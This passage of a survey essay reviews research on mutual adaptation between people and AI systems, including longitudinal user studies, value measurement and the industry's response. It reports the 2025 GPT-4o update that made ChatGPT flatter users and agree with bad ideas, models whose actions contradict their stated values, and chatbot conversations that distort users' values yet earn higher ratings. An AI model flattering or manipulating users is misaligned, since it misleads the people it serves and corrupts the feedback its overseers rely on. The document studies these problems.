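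Benk and Sokol describe a hypothetical hiker at a fork in a foggy trail with a storm coming. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. Her trust in the tool was justified, but that doesn't show that she was right to look for the shortest path or to continue before the fog lifted.

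They distinguish three levels at which a decision can go well or badly:

1. Choice: which of the available options is best?
2. Strategy: how should the person decide, for example by following a rule, asking an expert or delegating to an AI tool?
3. Structure: what are the goals, the options and the criteria?

Trust calibration deals with one strategy, delegation, and assumes that someone has already settled the structure. Benk and Sokol think this works for "small-world" problems, where the possible states and outcomes are known. In "large-world" problems, some of them are unknown and may be unknowable. Benk and Sokol also object that if an AI system changes what the user wants, it changes the benchmark for judging whether she was right to trust it. This is close to Carroll and colleagues' problem of changing preferences.

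The experiment with planted false regulations would still be worth running, because whether a housing regulation exists is a small-world question. But the charity must also decide whether to send a letter at all when the tenant is afraid of losing her home, which is a large-world question. A caseworker could trust the assistant's legal citations to the right degree and still harm the tenant by sending a letter.

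The difficulty is how to score a decision without looking at its outcome. Benk and Sokol would judge whether the decision's structure reflected the person's goals and whether the strategy was appropriate, but they admit that most people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's choice a success. They report no experiment. Their proposal would change how researchers study AI advice if it were adopted, but in October 2026 it was too new for anyone to have done so.

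### The lead author's own follow-up studies

Hua Shen herself made the clearest use of the framework. In September 2024 she and others posted ValueCompass, a method based partly on the review for comparing people's values with those of language models. They asked people and models which values mattered in collaborative writing, education, the public sector and healthcare. One difference was that people often endorsed national security as a value, while the models largely rejected it.

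ValueCompass turns the review's long list of values into something researchers can measure, which is a change in method. But it measures the difference between people's values and models' values only once. To learn whether the people or the models had changed, researchers would have to question the same ones again.

In *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), Shen, Nicholas Clark and Tanushree Mitra tested whether models act on the values they state. They asked a model how much it agreed with a value in a given situation, then had it choose between an action that fitted the value and one that went against it. The test used about 14,800 actions across twelve cultures and eleven social topics. The models' choices often didn't match their stated values.

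The study is useful for anyone who measures alignment with a questionnaire, since a model whose answers favor privacy may still reveal a tenant's medical history. But it tests only models, so it falls entirely under aligning AI to humans.

### Studies of people and AI over time

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is more helpful for evidence of change in people. It introduces a browser extension that prompts people to rate a chatbot conversation soon after it ends, and again after they have probably acted on the advice. For example, if someone asks a chatbot for travel ideas and later gets a booking confirmation by email, the extension detects the email and prompts them to reconsider their rating.

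Eight people used it for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, 71 of which had a second rating. People changed their trust rating 40 times, 32 of them downward. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that the policy no longer existed. Ratings collected straight after the chat, as in most preference training, would not have captured that.

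The numbers need caution. Trust was the only one of five dimensions where the change was statistically significant, at $p = 0.045$. If a researcher runs five independent tests at the usual 5% level and nothing is going on, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 0.23$$

The extension may also have caused some of the change. One participant said the repeated questions made them more aware of how readily the chatbot agreed with them. Gebreegziabher and colleagues discuss this kind of problem and the small sample, and call the findings exploratory.

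The paper's discussion section describes alignment as mutual adaptation between people and AI, but its system never updates the chatbot, so the study can show only how people adapt. The paper uses the two-way view to interpret its results, but justifies its design mainly with older psychological research on how preferences change with time and experience.

*DoubleAgents* (2025) covers more of the loop over a shorter period. Ten people scheduled a simulated seminar, with four speakers and four dates, in two sessions on consecutive days. The system adapted to each person's policies, email templates and rules for when it should stop. Participants answered questions about trust and their comfort with automation before the first session and after each session. The study therefore tracks changes in both the system and its users, but all ten participants already used generative AI daily. They could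 get used to the tool in two days, but that is far too little time to lose a skill.

Fundal and Bizzoni (2026), in *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing*, measured influence in each direction separately. They had people write stories with one of four language models, taking turns for ten rounds, and analysed 87 of the stories. They scored how positive or negative each passage was and tested how well it predicted the tone of the next one:

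$$\text{tone of reply} = \text{constant} + \beta \times \text{tone of the passage before}$$

The model followed the person's mood more closely ($\beta = 0.232$) than the person followed the model's ($\beta = 0.091$), and the difference was statistically significant ($p = 0.010$). People also introduced more of the unexpected material, and their contributions shaped the next passage more than the model's did.

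These two numbers are the closest in the thirteen papers to the rates $b$ and $c$ in the toy model of the caseworker. Unlike in the worrying case, the AI did most of the adjusting. But matching the mood of a story is very different from adopting an opinion. Some of the match must also come from the plot, because both writers will probably keep the story gloomy for a while after a funeral. Fundal and Bizzoni didn't compare the results with pairs of human writers or run a later session to see whether any of the adjustment lasted. They don't cite the review.

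*Co-Alignment* has "bidirectional" in its subtitle, but none of its 79 references is to the series either. It does cite the 2016 paperclip game as an early exploration of two-way dynamics. Similar wording is poor evidence of influence because researchers could have reached the same idea from older sources.

Its main results come from an experiment on an eight-by-eight grid. An AI agent sees only the three-by-three area around it, while a simulated human sees the whole map and sends short messages, such as a direction or a number. The pair reached the goal in 85.5% of attempts when both adapted, compared with 70.3% when only the AI did.

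That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mutual adaptation, because the one-way version also lacked the learned messages, the instructor and the component that matched the two partners' internal representations. In separate tests, where the researchers varied parts of the system, the best version succeeded only 15.6% of the time. The paper's discussion of those tests doesn't explain why this is so far below 85.5%. Each attempt lasted at most 80 steps, and the paper says long-term effects remain unexplored.

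| Study | People | Period | Change measured in people | Change in the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gebreegziabher and colleagues | 8 | Two weeks | Ratings of the same conversation | None |
| *DoubleAgents* | 10 | Two days | Trust and comfort with automation | Adapted to each user's rules |
| Fundal and Bizzoni | 87 | One session | Tone and novelty of their writing | Tone and novelty of its replies |
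| *Co-Alignment* | None (simulated) | Up to 80 steps | Simulated behaviour | Trained during the task |

A wider survey suggests that these gaps are typical. Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, coded 50 works, 33 of them from 2023 or later. Seven showed people and AI adapting to each other, and 23 involved no adaptation by either. Only 11 of the 50 covered more than one episode of use.

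Moghaddam and Alipour stopped searching when new works no longer added categories to their scheme, so the 14% of their sample with mutual adaptation is not an estimate for the whole literature. But they searched for research on adaptive collaboration, where two-way studies should be easiest to find, so the share would almost certainly be lower in a sample of ordinary AI papers.

### What the AI companies measured, and why

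The largest early study of chatbot users over time came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in March 2025, a month before the meetings in Singapore and Yokohama. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to type or talk to ChatGPT, and to have personal or impersonal conversations with it, for four weeks. People who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use rather than the other way round.

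Pat Pataranutaporn and Lama Ahmad, who co-wrote the study, later became organisers of the CHI 2026 workshop. They had already studied people over a period of weeks when they joined, so they brought that experience to the bidirectional series rather than gaining it there.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Users quickly complained that the chatbot praised bad ideas and agreed with nearly everything, and OpenAI started to withdraw the update on 28 April, the day of the ICLR workshop.

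OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Results from standard tests and from trials with a small share of users looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It later admitted relying too much on short-term feedback without accounting for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

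This is the problem with the ibuprofen ratings at a much larger scale, since about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. A person may sincerely give a flattering answer a thumbs-up and regret it a month later. HCI researchers could have predicted the failure, and OpenAI's own testers nearly did. The episode also gave companies a reason, unrelated to any conference paper, to study their effects on users.

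In October 2025 OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests it runs before releasing a model. The new test checks whether a model's replies encourage an unhealthy attachment. This is a step toward what Shen and colleagues want, but because it tests only the model, it can't detect changes in users' lives, such as a lonely man no longer calling his friends.

Mrinank Sharma and colleagues came closer to studying users in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They looked for conversations that might distort someone's view of reality, give them values that were not really theirs, or lead them to act in ways they wouldn't otherwise have chosen. They found severe cases in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, which could still mean up to 1,500 in the sample. The rates were much higher in conversations about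 relationships and other personal matters.

Users rated the riskier conversations more highly, which is the most troubling finding. A developer who trained on those ratings would reward the influence that Sharma and colleagues warn about, which is how the system in Carroll and colleagues' example comes to convert Bob. Sharma and colleagues also found that risky conversations became more common over time, though a change in who uses Claude could explain part of that. They judged the risk from the text of the conversations and didn't follow anyone afterwards, so they don't know how many people were harmed.

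Two of the study's four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, so the study has a clear source in AI-risk research. Even without the bidirectional series, Anthropic would probably have had a reason to do the study, and OpenAI would probably have had a reason to test for reliance.

### Research that continues separately

Two studies from 2025 give a baseline for how divided the field was. *Mind the Gap!*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, examined coauthorship in 6,442 papers from twelve machine-learning and NLP conferences between 2020 and 2025. It compared AI safety researchers, who study risks such as deception by very capable systems, with AI ethics researchers, who study present harms such as bias. More than 80% of collaborations were within one group. About 5% of the papers accounted for over 85% of the links between the two groups.

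This fits the bidirectional series, where a few people who worked in both fields made many of the connections between them. But the division between safety and ethics differs from the one between alignment and HCI, and the twelve conferences don't include CHI. To see whether the series made a difference, someone would have to repeat the analysis with HCI papers and compare the years before and after June 2024. They would also have to leave out the series' own papers, because a single review with 24 authors creates 276 pairs of co-authors.

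*AI Safety for Everyone* (Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, 2025) surveyed mainly peer-reviewed safety research and found much practical work on existing systems. So the division between groups of people may be sharper than the division between the problems they study.

Some recent proposals stay within alignment research. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (2026) calls for training objectives that cover a whole series of interactions, in which both people and models change their behaviour. It grew out of an interdisciplinary workshop and draws on social science about how people build trust and coordinate. Its references include the 2019 Overcooked study by Carroll and others, another sign that researchers had already come to the subject independently.

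Unger and Narayanan, an economist and a computer scientist, reach similar questions through economics. They argue that AI research puts too much effort into replacing workers and too little into helping them, and they trace their alternative view to HCI. Among other things, they propose "white box" agents, which would show their sources, assumptions and intermediate steps so that people could intervene while the agent is working. The charity's assistant would then show the caseworker how it chose a regulation before it wrote the letter. Terry and colleagues had called much the same thing "process alignment" in 2023.

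Unger and Narayanan also explain why this is hard to build. Programmers have published huge numbers of projects with a record of every change, which developers can use to train AI. Lawyers and doctors have no comparable public archive of their work in progress. Companies are now collecting such records, often to automate those jobs, but the same data could help make systems that people can follow and correct.

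The weak results of human-AI teams are another reason for the interest in collaboration. Moghaddam and Alipour begin with a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Managers who get worse decisions after paying for an AI assistant have a practical reason to want research on the cause, even if they have no interest in alignment theory.

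Harvard's new Center for Human-driven AI Research and Methods (CHARM) starts from that kind of disappointment. In Harvard Gazette's *How to reject mediocrity*, co-founder Krzysztof Gajos describes a system that suggested antidepressants for patients who had already tried several without success. He and his colleagues spent years on how to present its suggestions, but the doctors' choices didn't become more accurate. The doctors eventually realised that the tool was drawing their attention away from the patient, whose understanding of the options and commitment to the treatment mattered most. The researchers concluded that they should have designed something to support the conversation between doctor and patient.

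Elena Glassman, another founder, has built a writing assistant that shows a researcher 25 or more comparable sentences from other papers and points out which patterns are common and which are rare. The researcher then writes her own sentence. Glassman wants to know which designs make people more capable in the long run and which weaken their skills.

That is the central question of aligning humans to AI, and CHARM's founders intend to answer it with evidence. But neither mentions alignment research in their Harvard Gazette interview. They talk about doctors, students and writers, and about research that universities can do but companies have little reason to.
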